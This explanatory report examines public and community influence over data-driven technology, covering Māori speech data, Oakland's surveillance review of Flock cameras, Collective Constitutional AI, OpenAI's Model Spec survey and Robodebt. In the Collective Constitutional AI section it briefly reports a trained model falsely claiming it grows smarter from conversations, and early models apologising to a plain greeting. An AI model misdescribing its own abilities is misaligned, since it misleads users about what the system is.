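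Dongyang Fan and colleagues at EPFL and ETH Zurich tested this more directly in 2025 by training models with 1.5 billion parameters with and without data from websites that block AI crawlers. Leaving these sites out barely affected general knowledge, but excluding major publishers lowered performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. The models were small, so the results may not fully apply to the largest ones, but they suggest that the source of the missing data matters more than the amount.

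Users can also change their data instead of withholding it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how people can influence a music recommender by coordinating changes to their playlists, without making the playlists less useful to themselves. This can promote a song, but it seems harder for a trustee to use in negotiations, because a company that learned of the plan could filter out the changes.

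The most successful British case of people withholding their data worked through political pressure. In May 2021 officials announced a new system for sharing family doctors' records in England, which treated patients as having consented unless they opted out. More than a million people quickly did, and the government paused the scheme, according to *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*. They were only about 2% of registered patients, so researchers would still have had an enormous dataset. Losing the public's trust was a bigger risk to the government than losing those records. A company has less reason to give in if its users have few alternatives or don't know that it holds their data.

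### Why scarce data gives more leverage

A group has the most leverage over a developer when the developer needs its data, cannot find a substitute and cannot take the data without asking. A blogger who withdraws her posts meets none of these conditions, because millions of others write about similar subjects and crawlers may have already copied her site. For a Māori speech recogniser, by contrast, English recordings are a poor substitute, and relatively few people can read Māori aloud or check a transcript.

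But scarcity alone does not stop a company from getting data. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, on web material that included 1,381 hours of Māori audio. That is more than four times what Te Hiku collected in its campaign, and OpenAI did not need Te Hiku's permission to use the audio. The licence can only bind people who get recordings or tools from Te Hiku.

The cooperation of people who know the language remains scarce. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Scoop (2024) that global technology companies set a lower standard for Māori pronunciation and do not involve proficient speakers in making their tools. He has a competing product to promote, but his explanation is plausible. A company can collect a thousand hours of audio automatically and still need someone to notice when the software has misheard a dialect or an old place name. Speakers can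 withhold this help even after their recordings have leaked.

This leverage is better for protecting a community's own project than for changing what large companies do. OpenAI can offer a mediocre Māori service, or none, and lose very few customers. Te Hiku's main achievement was its own use of the data, which gave Māori speakers an alternative to whatever the companies offered.

Te Hiku also needed funding that didn't depend on selling the recordings. Scoop reported in 2019 that the New Zealand government had awarded $13 million to Papa Reo, the language technology project that Te Hiku leads. The funding covers seven years from 2020. When it ends, Te Hiku will need income from its services, another grant or a commercial partner. A partner that pays for the computing may well ask for access to the recordings.

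## Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission: residents who review police technology

Volunteers on the Privacy Advisory Commission in Oakland, California, review surveillance technology before the police and other city departments may use it. The commission doesn't own any of this technology, and the elected city council can reject its advice. Unlike the Māori speakers who could choose whether to record phrases for Te Hiku, a driver in Oakland can't choose whether a police camera photographs her licence plate. She can't switch to another police force either, so her main way to influence the cameras is through the city.

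The commission has nine seats: one for each of the seven council districts, one for the councillor elected citywide and one for the mayor, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025). The politicians who receive its advice therefore also choose its members. A 2018 city ordinance governs the reviews. NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by an association of criminal defence lawyers, found that most similar laws in other American cities require an impact report and a use policy for each new technology, and that almost all leave the decision to elected politicians.

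### What the police have to submit

Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) applies to software and devices that collect or analyse information about identifiable people or groups. Its examples include licence-plate readers, gunshot detectors, body cameras and programs that monitor social media. It exempts the police department's case files and records systems, so an AI tool that only summarised case files would probably not need review.

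The impact report has to explain how the technology works, what it costs, how it could harm civil liberties and whether a vendor will hold the data. It must also describe the alternatives and what happened when other cities used the technology. The use policy sets rules that a court can enforce, such as who may search the data and how long the police can keep it. For example, the police have drafted a policy for tools that extract data from a car's onboard computers. They would have to get a search warrant and, after 30 days, delete anything irrelevant to an investigation, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Special Meeting Agenda* (2026).

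The commission has 90 days to respond. If it misses this deadline, the consequences depend on what it is reviewing.

| What the commission reviews | What it can recommend | What happens if it misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for a new technology | Adopt, change or reject it | The police can go to the council without its advice |
| Policy for a technology that predates the ordinance | Adopt, change or reject it | The council has four meetings to approve the technology, or the city must stop using it |
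| Annual report on an approved technology | Continue, change the policy or stop | The police can send the report to the council without its advice |

Before the council approves a technology, it must consider the commission's recommendation and then find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil rights, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. Every year, the council must consider whether the benefits still outweigh the costs. If it decides they don't, the city must stop using the technology.

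Anyone can sue to enforce the ordinance or a use policy. People the city has surveilled illegally can claim at least $1,000, or $100 per day of the violation, whichever is greater. Someone the police tracked illegally for 30 days would get at least $3,000, plus legal fees. But residents can't sue just because the council ignored the commission's advice.

The review starts automatically, as at level 4 of Ovadya and colleagues' scale, but, as at level 1, its result doesn't bind the council.

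### The licence-plate camera contract of 2025

Flock Safety, a company based in Georgia, makes cameras that photograph passing vehicles and software that reads their licence plates. Police can search the records to find out where a car has been, or get an alert when a stolen car passes a camera. The software sometimes misreads a plate, so officers need to check the photograph, according to the Oakland Police Department's *Automated License Plate Reader Surveillance Impact Report* (2023).

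Oakland's camera network was partly a state project. In 2024 the California Highway Patrol hired Flock to install about 480 cameras in the city and on nearby freeways, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom Announces Contract to Install 480 New High-Tech Cameras* (2024). The Oaklandside's *CHP to control Oakland's 300-camera vehicle surveillance network* (2024) reports that Brian Hofer, then a member of the commission, had already pointed out that the city's ordinance wouldn't apply to the Highway Patrol.

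In 2025 the Oakland police asked for their own two-year contract with Flock, worth $2.25 million. It would keep about 290 cameras running, add up to 40 that can turn and zoom, and let the police connect private security cameras to the system. They needed a new use policy to connect private cameras. In October the commission voted 4–2 to advise the council against adopting that policy, according to Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*.

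The commission was concerned that the data could reach other agencies and that Flock might not protect it, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). Oakland is a sanctuary city, meaning it limits its cooperation with federal immigration enforcement. That summer, the news site 404 Media had reported that local police in other states were searching Flock data to help immigration agents.

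Soon after the vote, Hofer and another commissioner, Sean Everhart, resigned. Local News Matters reports that they blamed a growing emphasis on mass surveillance in both the council and the commission. On 18 November the council's Public Safety Committee split 2–2 on the contract, according to Piedmont Exedra. Another committee then fast-tracked it to the full council, which approved it by seven votes to one on 16 December after four hours of discussion. Carroll Fife cast the only vote against it, according to KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras*.

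The council attached conditions that addressed several of the commission's objections. Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network* lists bans on sharing data with immigration authorities or for other states' investigations of abortion or gender-related care, and a requirement that two officials approve any new data sharing. The council also required quarterly independent audits and a competitive tender within 18 months. Campaign groups and many residents had raised the same concerns, so the conditions can't be credited to the commission alone.

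One of the council's required findings was that nothing cheaper or less intrusive would work as well. Because the tender was delayed, councillors had no competing offers and little basis for that conclusion. ACLU of Northern California's *Coalition Letter*, written by opponents of the contract, objected that Flock's competitors Axon, Motorola and Genetec sell similar systems.

### A contract that nobody signed

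The council's vote only authorised city officials to sign the contract. Nearly a year later they still hadn't signed it, and neither the city nor Flock would say why, Urbach reports in *Flock cameras roll even though Oakland has yet to sign contract*. In the Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), a local blogger said the police were probably still using the cameras under an agreement with the Highway Patrol. He had also seen speculation that the city was waiting for the outcome of a lawsuit, but nobody had confirmed either explanation.

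The cameras recorded about 638 million licence plates in 2025, or 1.7 million a day. By August 2026 the police had not added the zoom cameras or connected the private ones, so opponents of the expansion had got much of what they wanted, though not because of the commission's vote. But conditions that depended on the contract, such as penalties or audits that Flock had to accept, did not bind the company, although rules that the council wrote into the police's own use policy could apply without Flock's signature.

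Restrictions on data sharing are also hard to enforce once another agency has access. The police had let a regional intelligence centre search Oakland's Flock data because it met their requirements in 2024. Between October 2024 and November 2025, the centre made 374 searches, of which 226 concerned the federal firearms agency, the ATF. The centre had also allowed the Western States Intelligence Network to search on its behalf. The police concluded that some of the searches broke a state law on licence-plate data and cut off the centre's access in November 2025.

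The police discovered this through an internal audit and presented it to the commission in July 2026. This is good evidence that internal audits can work. It also shows how much the commission relies on the police for information, because it cannot search the access records itself. The commission asked for more details in the next annual report.

A month before that presentation, the commission had reviewed the police's report on the cameras for 2025. It voted 5–0 that their benefits outweighed the costs and that civil liberties were safe, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026). This doesn't directly contradict its October vote, since someone can accept the existing cameras and still oppose connecting private ones. But the commission's membership had also changed, and only three of the seven members from September 2025 took part in the June 2026 vote.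 Politicians who appoint a commission's members can respond to advice they dislike by waiting for members to leave and replacing them.

### Bans that commissioners proposed

The commission has had more success with technology that the police were not yet using. In 2019 Hofer and a fellow commissioner, Heather Patterson, proposed banning city departments from using facial recognition (CityLab, 2019), and the council adopted the ban that summer. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *PAC July 2 Special Meeting Packet* (2020) lists two more bans they proposed in 2020. One covered predictive policing (algorithms that forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it), and the other covered software that identifies people from a distance by their voice, walk or other physical traits.

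The council added both bans to the ordinance in 2021. The police may not use these technologies or ask another agency for information obtained with them. They may still map past crimes and analyse DNA in their laboratory. The bans don't apply to private landlords or shops.

The facial recognition ban was easier to pass because the Oakland police weren't using the technology and their chief couldn't point to cases it had solved. By the time of the Flock vote, hundreds of cameras were already in place and many business owners wanted to keep them. In March 2026, the police oversight board in neighbouring Berkeley warned its council that a city's leverage over a vendor "is highest before signing" and shrinks once the police have built their daily work around the product (City of Berkeley, 2026).

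The ban on predictive policing also lasts longer than the commission's advice. New commissioners can't undo it, because only the council can change the ordinance.

### How San Diego came to withdraw its approval

San Diego has a similar board, which also failed to persuade its city council. In November 2025 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026) advised the council to stop using licence-plate readers until the police had made changes. It said that both Flock and the police were violating the city's surveillance ordinance. The council kept the cameras, and a majority voted for them again in mid-2026. The council had already reduced the board's role in 2024 by exempting more kinds of technology from review.

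In November 2026 the San Diego city council unanimously withdrew its approval of the Flock system, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026). The vote followed news that police had used the cameras in an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he allegedly had an inappropriate relationship. One councillor asked the police chief why nobody had told the council that police could track people who weren't suspected of a crime, and the chief said he didn't know.

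The scandal and public outcry probably did much more to change the vote than the board's advice a year earlier. But the ordinance helped by requiring an annual vote on each technology, which the council's president moved up from December. Without that requirement, opponents would first have had to persuade someone to reopen a decision the council had already made several times.

A unanimous vote didn't remove the cameras, which are tied to a streetlight contract with another company. They will stay up until the city and Flock agree on how to take them down.

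The San Diego police deny misusing the system and say they audit every search weekly. Both statements could be true, because an internal audit checks searches against the police's own understanding of the rules. If the police consider it acceptable to track a victim, their audit will not flag it. An outside auditor might have asked whether the council had ever agreed to this use.

### An ethics committee that reviews predictive models

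West Midlands Police in England and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set up an ethics committee in 2019. It reviews the force's data projects, including models that predict who will commit crimes, and publishes its papers and minutes. Its advice isn't binding, and the chief constable makes the decisions.

In 2020 the committee considered a model meant to predict who would commit a first violent offence with a gun or knife within two years. The developers had found a coding error that made the model look far more accurate than it was. The committee refused to support continuing the project in its existing form, and the police never used the model in their operations.

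The committee had two advantages over Oakland's commission. West Midlands Police led the model's development, so the committee could learn about its errors from the people who had built it, whereas the Oakland police would have to ask Flock. The committee also saw the model before officers depended on it. Publishing the papers also let journalists report the error, which would have made it awkward for the chief constable to proceed.

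Such a body's advice matters most when it differs from what the police want, which happens much less often than agreement. The share of its recommendations that a council or police chief follows would therefore be a poor measure of its influence. On one evening in June 2026, Oakland's commission endorsed all six of the annual reports on which it had to make a finding, covering drones, infrared cameras and other tools. If the council kept all six technologies, it would have followed the commission's advice six times without changing anything.

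### Should the commission have a veto?

If the commission's vote had been binding, it would have stopped the Flock contract in October 2025. But four unelected volunteers would have overruled seven elected councillors, and voters who wanted the cameras could not have removed those volunteers at the next election. A compromise would be to require a larger council majority to reject the commission's advice. That might help in close cases, but it would not have changed the Flock decision, because seven of eight votes would satisfy almost any such rule.

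Los Angeles gives civilians more authority than Oakland does. Its Board of Police Commissioners, five civilians appointed by the mayor, oversees the police department. In July 2026 the board approved suspending the deployment of Flock's cameras until the city had gathered more public comment and reviewed its vendors and data sharing, according to KESQ's *LA police commission OKs suspension of Flock cameras amid contract talks* (2026). The board acted on a report by its inspector general, who had examined two months of police data. Oakland's volunteer commissioners have no comparable investigative staff.

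The case is better evidence for the value of professional investigators than of a binding vote. The investigators could tell the board what the cameras had achieved and where the controls were weak. The vote is harder to judge because three days earlier, the Los Angeles police had announced that they had stopped working with Flock, and their contract with the company had expired. The inspector general also recommended that the board approve every agreement with a camera vendor, however small.

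Two changes would probably help Oakland more than giving the commission a veto. The council could forbid the police to use a system until officials have signed a contract that includes the council's conditions. It could also pay for an auditor who answers to the commission and can inspect Flock's access records directly. Neither change would take the final decision away from elected politicians. The auditor would need Flock's cooperation, which the city could demand most easily before signing a contract.

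### The police case against delay

Police departments argue that reviews and restrictions keep useful tools from officers. San Diego's police say the city's 500 cameras have helped solve 941 cases and recover 689 stolen vehicles since 2023. In Los Angeles, alerts from licence-plate readers led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles in two months. A review that takes several months can delay help for people whose cars have been stolen or whose relatives are missing.

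These figures don't show how many of the cases the police would have solved without the cameras, but it would be unreasonable to assume they would have solved them all. The better reply is that the ordinance already limits delay. The police can keep using older technology while the commission reviews it, and they can use an unapproved tool temporarily in an emergency or at an event with at least 10,000 people. After 90 days they can go to the council even if the commission hasn't finished.

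In the Flock case, the council voted less than three months after the commission did. City officials then left the contract unsigned for almost a year. According to the blogger interviewed by the Oakland Review of Books, the police had called the additional cameras absolutely necessary to keep reducing crime. Even if the cameras were that urgent, the commission's review accounted for only a small part of the delay.

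### Who has time to serve

The commission needs five members present to make decisions. In July 2026 it had only six members, so two absences would have cancelled a meeting. The workload is also heavy for volunteers. The minutes of the June meeting record no discussion of four of the six annual reports the commission endorsed. The members may have studied them at home, and some of the tools may be uncontroversial. But the council has to rely on the commission's findings when it decides whether to keep a technology.

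Vacancies also affect which residents are represented. The seat for District 5, which includes the largely Latino neighbourhood of Fruitvale, was empty in May 2025, according to the commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* for that month. It was also empty in September. The main dispute that year was whether camera data could reach immigration authorities. Fruitvale residents could still speak at meetings, but they needed a free evening, and an undocumented immigrant might well hesitate to criticise the police in public.

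Paying commissioners might make these seats easier to fill. It would also help people with less flexible jobs serve alongside lawyers and privacy campaigners, who often know the technology well but don't necessarily share their neighbours' priorities. For example, some residents of neighbourhoods with many car thefts want more cameras, and a commission that never hears from them would give the council poor advice.

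## Collective Constitutional AI: members of the public who write a model's rules

Oakland's commissioners review technology that a vendor has already built. In 2023 about 1,000 Americans took part at an earlier stage, proposing and voting on rules that developers then used to train a language model. Anthropic ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public participation in technology. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe the resulting model was the first language model fine-tuned on rules collected from the public. The models of that year are long out of date, but the organisers published nearly every decision they made, so readers can see where the public's influence stopped.

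### How a model learns from written principles

Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, starts from a list of principles called a constitution, such as "Choose the response that least invades privacy." The model answers difficult requests, criticises its answers using a principle and rewrites them, and the developers train it on the rewritten answers. Next, the model produces two answers to each of many prompts, and a grader model picks the one that fits a principle better. The developers use these choices to train another model to score answers, then train the original model to produce answers that score well.

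Suppose a user asks for a neighbour's phone number. One answer explains how to search for it, and the other suggests leaving a note at the door. Under the privacy principle, the grader picks the second answer. After training on many such comparisons, the chatbot should also respond carefully to privacy requests that weren't in the training prompts.

Developers can also train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a constitution is more transparent, because the public can read and debate a list of principles but can't do the same with thousands of choices by paid raters. However, reading a rule doesn't show whether the model follows it. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained with a constitution follows any particular principle.

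### Who took part, and what they could propose

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population by age, gender, income and region. It couldn't match them by race because its software didn't record race. Participants also had to have read news about generative AI in the previous four months and discussed it with friends or family in the previous month. In trials without this filter, people sent in more nonsense and off-topic remarks.

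The filter excluded people who take little interest in AI, although an employer or a government office may still use it on them. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not distort the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product have not both read about it and discussed it.

Participants used Polis, an open-source website on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After voting 30 times, they could add statements for others to vote on, but they could not discuss statements with each other. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven based on Anthropic's own constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The average participant voted fewer than 40 times, so most people never saw most of the statements.

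CIP moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic, and only 275 remained. It removed duplicates, insults and gibberish, but also proposals that a constitution could not put into effect, such as one to keep people with a criminal record from using AI. The technical reason was sound, because a list of principles for choosing between answers can't control who opens an account. But excluding these proposals meant the public could decide only how the chatbot should talk, and had no say in who could use it, what data it learned from or what it cost.

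### Why most people's support was not enough

The organisers wanted statements that different camps agreed on, rather than those with the most support overall, so they used Polis to identify the camps. The software treats each person's votes as coordinates and uses principal component analysis to compress them into a flat map, on which people who voted alike are close together. It then divides the map into clusters, which in this case produced two groups, with 708 and 386 people before the organisers removed invalid entries. Members of a group had similar voting records but did not necessarily share a party or a background.

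Each statement then received a score for "group-aware consensus", which is the estimated probability that a member of the first group agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for the second:

GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored 0.723. A statement gets that score if about 85% of each group agree with it. In the following example, group A has 65 people and group B has 35.

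| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should admit its mistakes | 56 of 65 | 30 of 35 | 86% | 0.74 | Kept |
| The AI should never give medical advice | 65 of 65 | 24 of 35 | 89% | 0.69 | Removed |
| The AI should put the common good first | 60 of 65 | 14 of 35 | 74% | 0.37 | Removed |

The rule on medical advice has more supporters than the rule on mistakes, but too few of them are in group B. The votes in this table are invented, but the real process rejected both a statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights and one that put individual liberty before collective welfare. The constitution therefore doesn't settle which should come first, and the model has to choose whenever a request brings the two into conflict. A process that keeps only statements everyone accepts tends to leave out the questions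 people most need decided.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. This is partly right, because how well the formula protects a minority depends on how its members are split between the groups. Suppose ten of the 100 people in the example oppose a statement that everyone else supports. If all ten are in group B, the score is 0.71 and the statement fails. If six are in A and four in B, the score is 0.80 and it passes. Disabled people may well be spread across both groups, and the formula would then protect them no better than an ordinary supermajority rule.

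The organisers set the threshold to match the size of Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They knew that training worked with a document of about that size, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They did not base the threshold on a theory of how much agreement a rule needs, and if Anthropic's constitution had been longer, they would have included statements with less agreement.

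### From "should not be scary" to "least scary"

The organisers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for the grader, which left 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They tried to change as little as possible, but under the new wording the grader compares answers instead of holding each to a minimum standard, so it can reject a respectful answer in favour of a more respectful one.

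One of the 75 principles asks for the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's constitution refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution began a story about a girl alone in a house at night. People who don't want AI to be scary probably didn't mean to rule out ghost stories. The organisers could have found this out by showing participants how a model behaved under each rule, which Huang and colleagues suggest doing in future.

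Another principle favours responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to become smarter as it saw more data. The other model answered, more accurately, that conversations didn't change what it knew. Huang and colleagues cite this as a sign that the public's model follows its constitution. But that constitution also requires honesty, and the participants never decided which principle should take priority.

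### How the two models compared

Anthropic trained both models with the same data, settings and number of steps, so that only the constitutions differed. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
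|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo points) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The models were about equally capable and helpful. The gap of 22 points in the last row means raters would prefer one model in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, an earlier blog post, reports no significant difference. It is unclear which model did better on this measure, because the research paper calls the score harmlessness in the text but harmfulness in the table.

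The public's model was less biased in all nine categories of a test called BBQ, which include disability and physical appearance, although Anthropic describes the difference as small. Some BBQ questions can't be answered from the text provided. For example, a passage might mention a young and an old applicant and ask which of them was bad with computers. A biased model picks the old one instead of answering that it can't tell. The emphasis on accessibility may explain the improvement on disability. The improvement in the other categories could come from the principles on sticking to facts, which discourage guessing.

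The public's model was also more cautious in political surveys. It declined to give opinions more often, and its answers resembled those of every political group slightly less than the other model's did, even though a representative sample of Americans had helped write its rules. That outcome is acceptable if people want a chatbot to be more neutral than they are.

Anthropic's engineers made another important decision that participants never saw. Early versions of both models answered "hey" by apologising for previous harmful responses. The engineers fixed this by giving harmlessness less weight in training, and found that the weighting mattered far more than they had expected. Anthropic also doubted that its team could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented the method. Members of the public who wrote a constitution would therefore still need specialists to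 train a model on it, and tests to check whether the specialists had succeeded.

### What reached Claude

The instructions told participants that the AI would be "widely used" and that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab." But Anthropic trained the public's model for research and kept its own constitution for Claude. In March 2024 it announced that it had added to Claude 3's constitution one principle from the experiment, on understanding and accommodating people with disabilities.

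That is more influence than most surveys have on a product. But the participants did not choose which of their 75 principles Anthropic would adopt, and they could not have objected if it had adopted none. On the scale Ovadya and colleagues propose, the process came close to level 3 for the research model, because the organisers trained it on the rules the public had approved. For Claude it was only level 1, which is non-binding advice.

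### OpenAI's survey of 2025

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to compare answers to sensitive requests instead of voting on principles. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of between five and 20 requests and explained the rankings. This avoids a weakness of the 2023 experiment, in which people could agree that a chatbot should be fair and still disagree about what a fair answer looks like.

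A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Most of their disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had earlier been trained on human preference data. That training may explain some of the agreement, so the 80% figure may overstate how closely the Model Spec matches the participants' views.

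Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a software vendor's summary, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants supported allowing political messages tailored to particular people and erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI adopted neither change. It said the first could enable political targeting on a huge scale, and it put off the second for more research.

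The decision on political messages is easy to defend. A persuasive letter looks harmless to someone judging a single request, but OpenAI has to consider what happens if a campaign orders ten million of them. This is a reason to give participants more information and time before they decide, but it doesn't show that the company should make the final decision. OpenAI also didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

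The survey could most easily influence behaviour that a dissatisfied user could already change herself. OpenAI divides its rules into hard limits, which nobody outside the company can override, and defaults, which users or business customers can change with an instruction. It was less willing to accept changes to rules higher in this hierarchy.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) confirms that staff from across the company still give final approval, and it describes public input as feedback. It also acknowledges that the models don't fully follow the document, partly because training lags behind changes to the text. OpenAI has published tests that measure compliance. An outside body would need such tests if its rules were ever to bind the company. No leading developer appears to have given the public a binding vote on the rules of a model in use in 2026.

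### Consultation and power

In 1969, the planner Sherry Arnstein arranged public participation on a ladder with eight rungs. She classed consultation as tokenism because people can speak but can't make sure anyone acts on what they say. Citizens gain power only on the top three rungs, where they share decisions with officials or make them alone.

In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) discusses this ladder and develops a four-tier model of a "Right to AI" for cities. He wants residents to have documents they can understand, real power when they participate, and a way to contest decisions and obtain redress. By this standard, Anthropic and CIP did well on documents, since they published both constitutions, the voting data and the code. They did much less to give participants power, and they offered no redress. If Anthropic had deployed the public's model and it had broken the public's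 rules, participants could have complained only to Anthropic.

Mushkani also warns against treating disagreement as noise. At one of his Montreal workshops, residents compared images from the original model with images from one retrained on local people's preferences. They preferred the retrained model 700 times and the original 300 times, a ratio of more than two to one, but gave 1,100 neutral judgments. Mushkani argues that the many neutral judgments show the residents had not settled the matter, and that a city should discuss it further before training a model on the result. Anthropic and CIP instead kept the statements with high agreement and dropped the rest.

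### Facebook's binding votes, 2009–2012

A company can promise users a binding vote and still keep control. In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of use, and many users feared that it was claiming permanent rights to their photos and messages. After protests, it restored the old terms and promised to let users vote on future changes. Under the system it set up, a proposal went to a vote if it drew more than 7,000 comments, and the result was binding only if at least 30% of active users took part.

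| Vote | Votes cast | Share of users | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 666,000 | 0.3% | 74% for the new terms | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | About 343,000 | 0.04% | 87% against the new policies | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | About 669,000 | 0.07% | 88% against changes that included ending the votes | Adopted them |

By December 2012 Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result needed 300 million votes. In practice, the system never rose above level 1 on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues, although it looked like level 4 because enough comments triggered a vote whether or not the managers wanted one. Facebook followed its own rules to the end, including by holding a vote on whether to abolish the votes.

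The low turnout doesn't prove that users were content. Few people read terms of use, and many probably never heard about the votes. Those who voted may not have been typical. Some of the 88% may have objected mainly to other parts of the package, such as sharing data with Instagram. But 30% was an unrealistic threshold for a free website, since fewer than 10% of members vote in board elections at most American electric cooperatives.

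Random selection would have solved the turnout problem. A random sample of 1,000 users measures opinion to within about three percentage points, and the company can pay those people to study the question first. Anthropic and OpenAI each consulted about that many people, but neither promised to be bound by the result. Facebook did promise, but on a condition its users could hardly meet. A company that wanted to share power could agree to be bound by the decision of a small sample, although it could later repeal that rule, as Facebook did. Members of the Inference Cooperative are in a stronger position because they can dismiss the manager.

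### Citizens' assemblies and a council for constitutions

Governments have also asked randomly selected citizens about AI. In Taiwan, the digital minister Audrey Tang worked with CIP on "Alignment Assemblies", which Sanders and colleagues describe as a way for the public to collaborate with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. More recently, after three sessions over three months, about 150 people from all 27 EU countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, with AI as one of several topics. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, the Commission said the recommendations would "inform" its work, which is again level 1.

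Assemblies may appeal to people who distrust both companies and governments. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans consider government regulation of AI urgent, but few agree on who should do it. He hopes that consulting the public will reduce anxiety about AI and speed up its adoption. That is a risky reason to hold an assembly, since its members might conclude that adoption should slow down.

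Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would choose three model constitutions. Members would train for three months and then serve for two years. A company that wanted to sell AI to the federal government would have to train its model on one of the three. Companies could refuse and give up those contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so. He also expects large private customers to prefer models that meet the same standard.

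This would bind companies more firmly than any of the consultations did, because the government would enforce the rules through its purchases. A company couldn't abolish the council the way Facebook abolished its votes, though Congress or a president might. The council's main weakness is that it would select constitutions rather than draft them. The candidates would come from AI companies, research organisations and petitions with at least 100,000 signatures. A company can write a constitution far more easily than a group of patients can collect that many signatures, so the council might be choosing among documents the industry had written.

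The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would help prepare the training materials, test models trained on each constitution and recommend changes when AI advanced. The 100 members would know little about AI except what this agency and its experts told them, at least at first. They would be better able to question its advice if they could hire their own experts and order tests themselves.

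## Robodebt: an automated system owned and run by a government

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments it believed people had received in error. The government owned and ran the system, and the ministers in charge answered to an elected parliament, but the scheme was unlawful and wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money. Like the citizens' council that Frazier proposes, ministers and watchdogs depended on government officials for much of what they knew about the scheme.

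Robodebt's central step was a division that anyone could check on paper, and the system used no machine learning, so its failure cannot be blamed on an algorithm too complex to understand. The case matters for AI because the people who knew about the error did not get it corrected for four years, and they would have struggled more with a model whose errors were harder to find.

### Dividing a year's income by 26

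Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the scheme used the tax office's total for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system divided the annual total evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the average was higher, the department asked her to prove that she had not under-reported her income, and demanded repayment if she could not.

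Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. (All amounts are in Australian dollars.)

| | Each of the 13 fortnights in work | Each of the 13 fortnights on benefits | Total on benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |
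| What she declared | Nothing to declare | $0 | $0 |
| What averaging assigned to her | $1,000 | $1,000 | $13,000 |
| Debt | None | $450 | $5,850 |

She declared everything correctly and owes nothing, but the system calculates $13,000 of undeclared income. To avoid the bill, she would need payslips that could be several years old, because the scheme covered income from as far back as 2010–11. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written for The Conversation by an expert who prepared a report for the later public inquiry, explains that averaging works for someone with a steady wage but fails for casual workers and for many students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

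Officials had averaged incomes before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that their income was regular. Robodebt averaged incomes whenever recipients failed to respond. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond. At that rate, averaging would have been the usual outcome, though officials later defended it as a "last resort".

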